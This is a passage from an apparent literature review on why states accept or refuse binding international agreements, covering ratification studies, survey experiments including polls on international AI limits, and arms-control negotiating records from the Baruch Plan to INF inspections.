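Chapman and Chaudoin reached almost the opposite conclusion about violent dictatorships in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*. They found that non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence tended not to join the court, and that democracies with little violence were the most likely to join. They agree with Simmons and Danner about peaceful democracies but disagree about a much smaller group of countries. Only about a hundred countries ratified during the period Simmons and Danner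 studied, so a different measure of violence or accountability could change the estimate considerably.

### The same rights with and without a court

Hill's *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* comes closest to holding a treaty's substance constant while varying who can enforce it. It compares ratification of the ICCPR with acceptance of the European and Inter-American human rights courts. The regional conventions protect nearly the same rights as the ICCPR, but their courts issue binding judgments, while the ICCPR's committee has much less authority. Members of the Council of Europe could choose whether to accept its court until 1998, and members of the Organization of American States still can.

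His sample covered 41 states from 1950 to 1998 for the European court and 29 states from 1969 to 2004 for the American court. Following Moravcsik's lock-in argument, he expected acceptance to rise and then fall as the level of democracy increased.

The results broadly fit. Autocracies almost never accepted the American or European court. In the Americas, acceptance was most likely at middle levels of democracy and dropped quickly at high levels, while in Europe it dipped only slightly at high levels. Uruguay accepted the American court about seven weeks after its first elected president in over a decade took office, and Chile did so five months after its first elected president since Pinochet. The United States, Canada and Jamaica had ratified the ICCPR but not accepted the American court.

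Autocracies were much more willing to join the ICCPR than to accept the European Court of Human Rights. The Soviet Union and several of its allies ratified the ICCPR under communist rule, and El Salvador did so in 1979 under a largely military government. The Soviet allies accepted the European court only after communism had fallen. States made nearly the same promises in both treaties, but a different set of states joined when a court could rule on those promises.

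The evidence is weaker for Europe, partly because the Council of Europe was moving to make its court compulsory as the former communist states joined. Some older cases don't fit well either. Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, all established democracies, had accepted the court by 1958. Italy and France supported a compulsory court in the negotiations Moravcsik studied, but did not accept it until 1973 and 1974.

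Hill also can't tell whether secure democracies stayed out of the Inter-American Court because they valued their control more or because they had less to gain. Moravcsik assumed that the loss of control is about the same for every government and that the benefits vary. If so, Canada could have considered the court no more intrusive than Chile did and still refused to join because it had less to gain.

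### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because several quite different reasons can lead a state to ratify.

| Reason for joining | Who should join | Who should stay out | Where researchers found the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state already complies | States with good records | States with bad records | Complaints about torture, among democracies; the International Criminal Court, in Chapman and Chaudoin's analysis |
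| Nobody will enforce the promise | States with bad records and weak courts | States with bad records and strong courts | The Convention against Torture, among non-democracies |
| The government wants to bind its successors | New or insecure democracies | Secure democracies and dictatorships | Regional human rights courts, especially in the Americas |
| The government wants its opponents to trust it | Unaccountable governments after a civil war | Accountable governments after a civil war | The International Criminal Court, in Simmons and Danner's analysis |

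Much of the conflict among these studies disappears once weakly enforced treaties are separated from strongly enforced ones. A bad record deters few governments from joining a treaty that nobody will enforce, and may even make joining more attractive. Governments that expect to lose tend to stay away when a body is likely to hear and decide cases against them, unless they want the constraint.

The violent dictatorships that joined the International Criminal Court are harder to explain, because dictatorships avoided the regional courts. A regional court can rule on unfair trials and censorship, which a dictator may rely on every day. The International Criminal Court deals only with the gravest crimes and depends on governments to hand over suspects. A dictator might therefore have joined because he thought the court was too weak to reach him, and his ratification would look the same as that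 of a leader who wanted to be bound.

Governments' behaviour after ratification can help to distinguish these motives. Simmons and Danner found that ratification was associated with tentative steps towards peace in the countries whose promises were least credible. But *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first*, a commentary in OpenGlobalRights, reports that Jo and Simmons acknowledged in later work on the court that killings of civilians had often fallen in the year or so before ratification. Some governments may have joined because they had already stopped such killings, in which case they gave up little by joining and the court had little effect on their behaviour.

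### Joining on easier terms

Most of these studies record only whether a state joined, although governments can reduce the cost of membership with reservations and opt-outs. Hathaway left reservations out because they are hard to measure consistently. When the United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992, for example, it declared that the treaty's main articles would not by themselves be enforceable in American courts. In Hathaway's theory, the cost of a treaty to a democracy comes from domestic enforcement, so the declaration removed much of that cost, but her data would still show an ordinary ratification.

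The Rome Statute forbids reservations, but it allowed a new member to exempt itself from the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Simmons and Danner found that only France and Colombia had done so. A member can also keep cases away from the court by trying them at home. In *Threats and Commitments*, a study of peace negotiations, Bates (2025) argues that the court's involvement makes the parties more likely to agree to domestic trials. These trials leave the state more control, although the threat of outside prosecution helps produce them.

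Withdrawal restores less control than it might seem to. A state can leave the Rome Statute with a year's notice, but it still has to cooperate on matters that arose while it was a member. The Philippines joined in 2011. In 2018, a month after the prosecutor began examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs, Duterte gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect in 2019. In March 2025, under a different president, the Philippine authorities arrested him on the court's warrant and sent him to The Hague. As the lock-in theory predicts, the government that joined had limited a successor's choices, but it was a third government that enforced the limit.

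Arms control treaties are often relatively easy to leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty forbids reservations but allows withdrawal on six months' notice. A state that is at war when the six months end must wait until the fighting stops, so governments that expected to need mines had good reason to leave while still at peace.

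These governments wanted to be able to use mines again, so keeping their promise had become more burdensome. The treaty had not subjected them to a foreign court or intrusive inspectors, but it had still limited their control, since none of them could lawfully have laid mines as soon as it changed its mind.

### What ratification studies can say about security

A government gains little from another country's promise not to torture its own citizens, but it may gain a great deal from a rival's promise not to build a weapon. Its decision to join an arms treaty therefore depends heavily on which other states join. The United States signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. In 2023 Russia revoked its ratification and said it was mirroring the American position. A statistical model that treats states as deciding largely on their own would not account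 for this dependence.

Democracies may also face less domestic enforcement in arms control than in human rights. A tortured prisoner may find a lawyer or a journalist, but few citizens know enough about a secret weapons programme to challenge it. This would weaken one of Hathaway's main reasons for expecting democracies to be cautious about joining treaties.

The International Criminal Court provides the closest evidence of sovereignty costs in these studies, because it can prosecute soldiers and their commanders. Countries with larger armed forces joined more slowly. If Simmons and Danner used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, they estimate that a country with twice the forces ratified at a rate about a fifth lower. They suggest that a large military gives prosecutors more possible targets and is also a strong lobby against the court. Both explanations concern exposure to outside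 judgment, but a powerful state might also have stayed out because it gained less from the court.

A closer test in security would copy the comparison that Article 22 made possible. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons all promise not to acquire them, but since 1997 they have been able to choose whether to accept the wider inspections in the International Atomic Energy Agency's model agreement. Brazil long declined, although its constitution already limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. Researchers could compare the states that accepted the wider inspections with those that accepted only the ordinary ones. If refusals came mainly from states with something to hide, fear of exposure would explain them better than a general dislike of outside authority. If many states with clean records and no military secrets near their reactors also refused, the case for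 sovereignty costs would be much stronger.

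## Survey experiments on giving up national control

States that accept an international court may differ from those that refuse it in ways that ratification studies can't measure, and treaties with courts often deal with different problems from treaties without them. A survey experiment avoids both difficulties. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read otherwise identical descriptions of an agreement that vary in how much control it takes from the country. Any difference in the answers, beyond chance, then comes from that variation. The drawback is that the respondents are citizens, not the governments that decide whether to sign.

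### One climate conference under four sets of rules

In *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) tested whether people object when their country gives up control over climate policy. In February 2016 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. All respondents read about a "Global Climate Conference" at which about 190 countries negotiate cuts in emissions.

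The conference rules varied in whether countries decided by consensus or by majority vote, and in whether decisions took effect automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. Consensus with legislative approval is closest to the present system. Under majority voting with automatic effect, a country could have to make cuts that its government had voted against and its legislature had never considered.

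Respondents then said whether they agreed that the conference "serves an important role in society" and should keep making decisions. The rules had no statistically significant effect on the average answer in either country. The table compares the rules that took away the most control with those that took away the least.

| Country | Change in the share who said the conference has an important role (95% confidence interval) |
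|---|---|
| United States | Between 5 points lower and 13 points higher |
| Germany | Between 15 points lower and 3 points higher |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that there is considerable room to give international institutions more authority. The American result makes a large backlash unlikely, but the German range includes a fall of 15 points, which would worry most governments. Only about 400 people read each version in each country, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

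Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. After respondents had given their opinions, the researchers asked how much control the process left their country. Both Americans and Germans thought automatic effect left less control, but only Americans thought the same of majority voting. Excluding respondents who twice failed a question about the rules (about a fifth of the Americans and 15 per cent of the Germans) did not change the findings.

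The rules didn't significantly change how effective respondents thought the conference was. This is evidence against the possibility that people disliked the loss of control but welcomed a conference that could get more done, so that the two reactions cancelled out.

Americans who believed that the process left their country with no control considered the conference less legitimate, whichever rules they had read about. The researchers assigned the rules but not the beliefs, so this result may not reflect a sovereignty cost. Someone who already dislikes climate policy may see a loss of control under any of the rules.

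The experiment also covers less than a treaty decision, because participants did not have to say whether their own country should join. Their strong opinions about climate change may have hidden any effect of the voting rules. Anderson and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on subjects such as immigration, taxation and security.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Researchers use conjoint experiments to test many features of an agreement at once. Respondents choose between two agreements whose features a computer assigns at random. The method comes from market research, where firms use it to learn how much a product's price or design matters to buyers.

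Suppose pollsters show each of 1,000 Norlanders a pair of fishing agreements. For each agreement, a computer uses separate coin tosses to decide whether it has a court, how long the notice period is, and what the catch limit is. The table shows possible results for the court.

| Pair shown | People | Agreements with a court | Times chosen | Agreements without a court | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
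| Both have a court | 250 | 500 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one has a court | 500 | 500 | 190 | 500 | 310 |
| Neither has a court | 250 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 440 | 1,000 | 560 |

People chose 44 per cent of the agreements with a court and 56 per cent of those without. Researchers call these shares marginal means, and both would be 50 per cent if the court made no difference. The 12-point gap understates how strongly people felt, because half the respondents saw two agreements that both had a court or both lacked one. Of the 500 people who could choose between an agreement with a court and one without, 62 per cent chose the one without. Coin tosses also set the notice periods and catch limits, so their effects average out.

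Respondents have to pick one agreement even if they dislike both, so these shares measure relative preference, not approval. Many researchers therefore also ask respondents to rate each agreement separately.

### Designs for the United Nations

Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera ran a survey experiment for *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022). Respondents in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States chose between alternative versions of the organization. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the versions differed in features including veto rights, the share of votes needed to pass a decision, how the United Nations should enforce its decisions and how binding they should be in different policy areas.

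The three researchers found widespread support for increasing or at least maintaining the organization's authority over its members. Preferences also depended on whether a reform would give the respondent's own country more or less influence. This fits the idea that people care about control, but suggests they care about their country's share of it at least as much as about its independence.

In LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states*, Koenig-Archibugi says the survey disproves the idea that publics are hostile to international institutions. This is somewhat too strong, because people who want to maintain the UN's authority accept no new loss of control, and most General Assembly resolutions are currently only recommendations. A choice between two versions of the UN also doesn't show whether a person would rather belong to neither.

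Ghassim, in *New Oxford/Dublin research*, reports majority support for a world government, which sounds far more intrusive than a binding agreement. But the proposed government was democratic and dealt only with global issues, so the description included reasons to like it as well as the loss of control.

### Money and influence

In *At What Cost?*, Brutger and Clark (2021) come close to testing financial cost and loss of control side by side. In July 2020 they surveyed about 1,875 American adults about either the United Nations or the World Bank. A control group read only about the organization's goals. Other groups also read about American influence (such as the Security Council veto), the cost (such as the roughly $10 billion a year that the United States gave the United Nations), or both.

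All respondents then said on a five-point scale whether American funding should rise or fall. Information about cost lowered the average by 0.155, and 7.5 per cent more respondents wanted to cut funding. Information about influence raised the average by 0.101, but this difference could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.074). Among respondents who read both, the effect was close to zero.

The averages conceal differences by ideology. Conservatives responded more favourably than liberals to news of American influence, by 0.538 points for the World Bank and by a less certain 0.321 points for the United Nations. Liberals tended to think it unfair that one country had so much power. The information about cost mainly put off liberals, although Brutger and Clark had expected it to put off conservatives most.

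Americans in this experiment learned how much control they had, not how much they would lose, and people may react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. The experiment also concerned funding for organizations the United States had already joined. Still, the results suggest that money can affect opinion at least as much as influence does. The American government has also justified leaving many international bodies partly as a saving for taxpayers, although Just Security points out that the United Nations' core budget pays for many of them.

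People who give an international organization a low rating may have different reasons for doing so. A respondent who dislikes the United Nations may object to its cost, its members or the policies it promotes without minding its authority over national governments. Researchers need to separate these reasons before they can use a poll as evidence of sovereignty costs. In 2019 David Bearce and Brandy Jolliff Scott studied how extensive popular non-support for international organizations is and what it represents.

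### International limits on AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between proposals that favoured innovation or safety, relied on governments or technology firms, and operated nationally or internationally.

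Safety mattered most, with people preferring proposals that favoured it over those that favoured innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred international to national rules, but by only about 3 points. If each feature varied independently, that means roughly 53 people in 100 would choose an international proposal over a national one.

Respondents preferred international rules in five of the seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so support was weakest in the two countries whose participation matters most to a limit on frontier AI. But respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many Chinese and American respondents could accept international rules even if they didn't prefer them.

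In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. They varied whether an AI agreement had global, multilateral, domestic or no enforcement, and expected that some people might be reluctant to give up sovereignty. They found strong support for some kinds of enforcement, but the strongest preference was for agreements with many participating countries. Their design comes closest to varying the loss of national control in an AI agreement, but respondents could support enforcement because it would restrain other countries.

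Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that people in the United States rated American dominance in AI as very important but still preferred that multinational bodies and public-private partnerships govern the technology. Respondents may want their country to lead and someone to supervise the competition. They may also not have realized that an international body could slow the leading country down.

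*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured agreement with a "global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans, a limit strict enough to resemble a compute cap. The item gave no details about who would inspect the data centres or what would happen to a country that built one anyway. The results also combine it with items on banning smarter-than-human AI and sentient machines, so the score doesn't measure opinion on a limit on computing power alone.

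None of these four surveys told respondents that an international limit on AI would reduce their own country's control over its decisions. Lundgren and Tallberg did ask whether countries should work together on global problems even when this reduces national sovereignty, and people who agreed had a stronger preference for international AI rules. But they asked about global problems in general and used the answers to sort respondents by attitude, so the results can't show how many people would change their minds about an AI treaty if told about the loss of control.

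That effect is therefore unknown, and the evidence on other subjects is mixed. The climate experiment found little reaction when people read about rules that took away control, but it described the rules neutrally, which opponents of a real treaty wouldn't do. When Malaysia was negotiating a Pacific trade agreement, a leader of an Islamic opposition party compared accepting it to "signing off our independence", and people protested in the streets. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, which uses four surveys of Americans, argues that people become more willing to leave an organization when someone presents leaving as good for the national interest.

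A direct test would describe the same compute cap to everyone and vary only who enforces it and who can change it. One group would read that each government checks its own firms, another that foreign inspectors may enter data centres, and a third that a majority of member states may also lower the cap. Half of each group would also read that their country would lose some control over its own decisions. To estimate a difference between two versions to within about 3 percentage points, the researchers would need roughly 2,100 people per version. They would also need to run the experiment in more countries, because data on public support for limiting AI are sparse in most of them (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

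Who employs the inspectors might matter as much as what powers they have. Li (2026) found in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* that trust in the governments and organizations that might govern AI follows geopolitical rivalry. A respondent might accept inspectors from a neutral agency but refuse the same inspectors if a rival state employed them.

### From voters to governments

Survey experiments are most relevant to the claim that governments refuse binding agreements because voters would punish them for giving up control. Governments could reasonably fear this, since De Vries, Hobolt and Walter (2021), in *Politicizing International Cooperation*, describe international cooperation as increasingly a matter of mass politics. But the experiments give the claim only limited support, because most people don't seem to react strongly to modest losses of control unless someone makes an issue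 of them.

Brutger and Clark cite research by Joshua Kertzer that compared officials with voters in 162 pairs of experiments and found that the two groups responded in the same direction in 98.1 per cent of them. Their initial attitudes can still differ. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that in many countries citizens trust international organizations far less than the governing class does. If officials are more favourable than voters, their refusal to sign an agreement probably has other causes than a general distrust of such organizations.

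Governments also answer to groups that make up only a small part of a representative sample. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. The 17 least populous states elect that many senators and hold less than a tenth of the population. A small, organized group can outweigh a larger number of people who mildly approve of an agreement. The National Rifle Association, for example, led a campaign against a United Nations treaty on the arms trade. In a debate over a compute cap, the firms that own the data centres would have far more at stake than the average respondent, and better access to ministers.

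Armed forces may differ from the public even more. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace or policing. Abbott and Snidal's theory predicts that governments will resist most in that field. Citizens may think mainly about what such rules would prevent other countries from doing, while a defence ministry also has to consider what inspectors would see at its own bases. If sovereignty costs are highest in security, the people who feel them are probably officials and officers, and researchers would have to look for evidence in what those people wrote and said during negotiations.

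## Negotiating records in arms control and dual-use technology

Negotiators produce cables, minutes and rejected drafts, and governments eventually release many of them. These records cover too few negotiations for statistical analysis, and officials write partly to make their own side look reasonable. But the records include proposed treaties that states never concluded, which the coded samples leave out, and some show what leaders told each other in private.

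### How to tell the explanations apart

A government that refuses to limit a weapon may object to losing control over its own decisions. It may also think that the limit would favour its rival, or doubt that anyone could catch the rival cheating. Ministers can give any of these reasons in a speech, so knowing which change to the draft would have persuaded them is more useful than knowing which reason they gave.

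| Explanation | Change that should bring agreement | What officials should write in private | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The same limit without outside inspectors, judges or majority votes | Worries about who would enter, interpret or decide | The government also refuses the limit when no outsider has a role |
| Unequal gains | Different limits, or a different order of disarming | Comparisons of the two arsenals | The government still refuses when the rival makes the larger cut |
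| Doubts about checking | Better detection, or more inspection of the rival | Estimates of how much cheating would go unnoticed | The government refuses inspections that its own experts consider adequate |

The two sides may also be deadlocked for different reasons. A government that fears inspectors will discover a military weakness, the motive in Coe and Vaynman's model, will resist them as firmly as one that objects to foreign authority. Researchers can distinguish the two motives only when someone offers an inspection that reveals less, or when the records show what the government was hiding.

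### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. On 14 June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan for an International Atomic Development Authority (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The authority would own or manage every atomic activity potentially dangerous to world security, and inspect and license the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to it wherever its work required.

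Few governments have ever proposed delegating so much authority. International staff would have managed factories on a state's own soil rather than just inspecting them.

Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto over punishment, because a permanent member could otherwise block action against itself. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving no time for long debate. He added this proposal himself. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American study on which he based the plan, had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

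The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working, and it would hand over technical knowledge in stages.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Under his draft, which he described again two years later in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), states would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months, and pass laws to punish violators within six. The United States would therefore have lost its bombs before any inspector had visited a Soviet plant.

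Gromyko's public objections were largely about control. He wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances", as Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) reported, and he argued that sovereignty meant each nation would punish violators within its own borders, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July. At the end of the month he corrected the impression that he wanted only national punishment and said that sanctions could be imposed by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this explanation. An October 1949 report by six powers concluded that the majority had put world security above sovereignty and contrasted this with the Soviet position, according to a summary in a document collection kept by ICAAD, an advocacy organization.

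Soviet cables from the autumn of 1946 complicate this account. The historian David Holloway discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. The inspection bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, so the offer conceded less than it might appear to, but Stalin evidently didn't find the word "inspection" unacceptable.

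Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Holloway argues that close attention to the negotiations doesn't mean Soviet leaders thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

If Gromyko was right, restoring the veto and removing the foreign managers would not have produced a working ban. The Soviet draft can't settle the question. It accepted the limit and rejected the outside authority, as a government worried about control would, but a ban without inspectors would also have let Stalin continue his bomb program in secret while the Americans destroyed their stock. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, suspected as much. In his cable of 26 June, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union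 (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946), he called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and inspection the basic issue.

The American terms were no easier for Moscow. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to outsiders and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. In 1948 Gromyko described the proposed authority as a kind of international trust run by American monopolies. The Commission had adopted the report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a body divided that way, giving up the veto meant accepting decisions made by states friendly to the United States.

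Unequal gains therefore probably decided the outcome. The Soviet Union might well have refused foreign managers anyway, but neither side offered terms that would have tested this.

### The test ban and the number of inspections

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests and began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) collects declassified American documents on the negotiations. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

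The Soviet Union at first demanded what amounted to a veto over each on-site inspection and wanted mostly local staff at the posts. It later dropped the veto, and the argument moved to an annual quota of inspections. A quota also protects a state's control by limiting in advance how often outsiders can enter.

| Period | Western position on inspections a year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 20 | Usually 3, then none from late 1961 |
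| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, then 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (a reported 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with a hint that this might go |
| 15 July 1963 | None, for a narrower ban | None |

The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports the fall to seven, and *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, describes the April offer.

The difference between three inspections and seven affected the chance of catching a cheat. Burr and Montford explain that a quota of 20 would have sampled a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid ten nuclear tests among those 100 events, and that inspectors picked events at random and recognized every test site they visited. Their chance of finding at least one test would have been about 90 per cent with 20 inspections, 53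 per cent with seven and 27 per cent with three. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, though they might have missed the signs of a test.

American doubts about checking compliance were therefore reasonable, but they did not produce a fixed inspection quota. According to an Eisenhower Library document held by ICAAD, Washington had insisted that any quota rest on scientific facts, not a political decision. Yet the Western figure fell by about four-fifths in a few years, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Some of the scientific data had also been wrong, and the American claim in 1959 that underground tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had believed later proved mistaken.

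Some American officials would have rejected a test ban regardless of how many inspections it allowed. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that only energetic testing in all environments could achieve or maintain superiority in nuclear weapons. Their objection was about the arms race, so better detection would not have answered it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the country faced a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

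Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection wanted to introduce spies. In his memoirs he gave a more revealing reason, that if Moscow had admitted inspectors, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." The quota is consistent with this worry about what a rival would learn, since a few visits to places of seismic interest reveal less than many.

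On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the British and American negotiators in Moscow that he would permit no inspections and withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, saw no use in arguing. He and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, without inspection. The negotiators finished the text within ten days.

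Inspectors were only part of the obstacle, since the Americans had already suggested a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962. In September 1961 Khrushchev rejected the idea even without inspectors, calling a ban on atmospheric tests alone a "dishonest deal" because the Americans had been preparing to improve their weapons underground, according to a chronology held by ICAAD. By July 1963 both countries had completed large series of tests, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Harriman cabled that Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing as the only government to refuse a popular treaty.

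The Americans were not giving up much either. In the ratification debate, a copy of which is in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator pointed out that all but one of the witnesses believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued and the government improved its own means of detection.

The records suggest that the complete ban failed because one side feared exposure and the other doubted that compliance could be checked. American military opposition also contributed. The partial ban seems to have succeeded because outsiders could detect violations without entering anyone's territory and because both rivals could keep developing weapons.

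### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, bans a whole class of weapons that many ordinary chemical plants could help to make. Its members must declare certain plants and accept routine visits to them. They must also accept challenge inspections, in which any member can demand a visit to any place on another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop a visit only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

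In 1984 the United States proposed mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal, when few people expected the Soviet Union to agree. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted them in August 1987. The Americans then had to consider foreign inspectors at their own weapons laboratories and defence contractors, and by 1991 Washington was asking for a weaker version.

This reversal is good evidence that the concern was the inspections themselves, which had become a real prospect. The limit on chemical weapons had not become more burdensome, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. Inspection was also no less useful than before for detecting Soviet cheating.

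Negotiators resolved the problem with managed access, a procedure that lets inspectors in but lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host can shroud equipment, turn off computers, put away documents, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random from a large building. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way. The host also has time to prepare, since it need not let inspectors past the perimeter until 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Britain had run practice inspections at its own military sites and concluded that the method could protect secrets. Because these inspections tested the feared harm directly, they made the British government more willing to accept inspectors.

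The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition required inspectors to have a search warrant to enter private premises without the owner's consent. Another banned sending samples collected in the United States abroad for analysis. The 1998 law implementing the convention repeated that ban and allowed the president to deny any inspection that might threaten national security.

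The president's power to refuse a challenge inspection is hard to reconcile with a treaty that gives members no right to refuse one. It does not excuse a refusal under international law, but in practice it gives back to the president a decision that the treaty took away. The rule on samples also returns some control to the inspected country, because inspectors must rely on laboratories there.

Opponents in the Senate also argued that hostile states would stay out or cheat. But the conditions on warrants, samples and refusals did not make cheating easier to catch, and would make it harder to catch if other members copied them. A legislature mainly worried about verification would not have asked for them. They are among the clearest signs in any of these negotiations that lawmakers were protecting national control, along with the secrets of firms and the armed forces.

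The protection has not been tested. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By the spring of 2001 they had a draft that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, accept some randomly chosen visits to them, and admit investigators if another member suspected a violation. The draft also provided for managed access, which would have let the inspected state limit what inspectors saw in order to protect sensitive information.

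On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that changes to the text could not save it. His main objections were that it was unlikely to catch cheats and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the other members suspended their conference for a year.

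Mahley's two reasons are compatible for this technology, although the first treats the inspections as too weak and the second as too intrusive. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a culture in minutes and sterilize the tank. Inspectors might therefore find no evidence at a site that had made weapons, yet learn a law-abiding firm's production methods at another.

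In early September 2001, about six weeks after Mahley's statement, the *New York Times* disclosed secret American biodefence work. The Central Intelligence Agency had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether a hostile group could do the same undetected. The disclosures support both of Mahley's reasons. The Nevada plant suggested that small programmes would be hard to find, and the United States had projects it would not have wanted to explain to visitors.

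The American record fits a concern with exposure better than a concern with cheating alone. If the United States had rejected the protocol mainly because it doubted the checks, it would probably have asked for more visits and broader declarations. Instead, its delegates had mostly worked to narrow both during the earlier negotiations, and the American pharmaceutical industry had opposed random visits. After the rejection, Washington proposed that each state pass its own criminal laws against germ weapons and tighten security in its own laboratories, which would leave enforcement largely to national authorities. There was little sign of unequal gains, because the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969 and the protocol would not have changed which weapons it could have.

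A general distaste for binding rules may also have contributed. The new administration rejected several agreements that year, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which involved no military inspections. But earlier American negotiators had also sought to protect biodefence sites and drug companies, even though their president publicly supported the biological weapons protocol.

### When rivals accepted inspectors

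The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

For 13 years each side could inspect the other's missile sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, a total of 185 visits. Khrushchev's offer, withdrawn in 1963, had been two or three a year. After inspectors named a site, the host had nine hours to take them there. The United States could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union could do the same outside an American plant at Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could X-ray large missile canisters,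 because the first stage of a permitted missile resembled that of a banned one.

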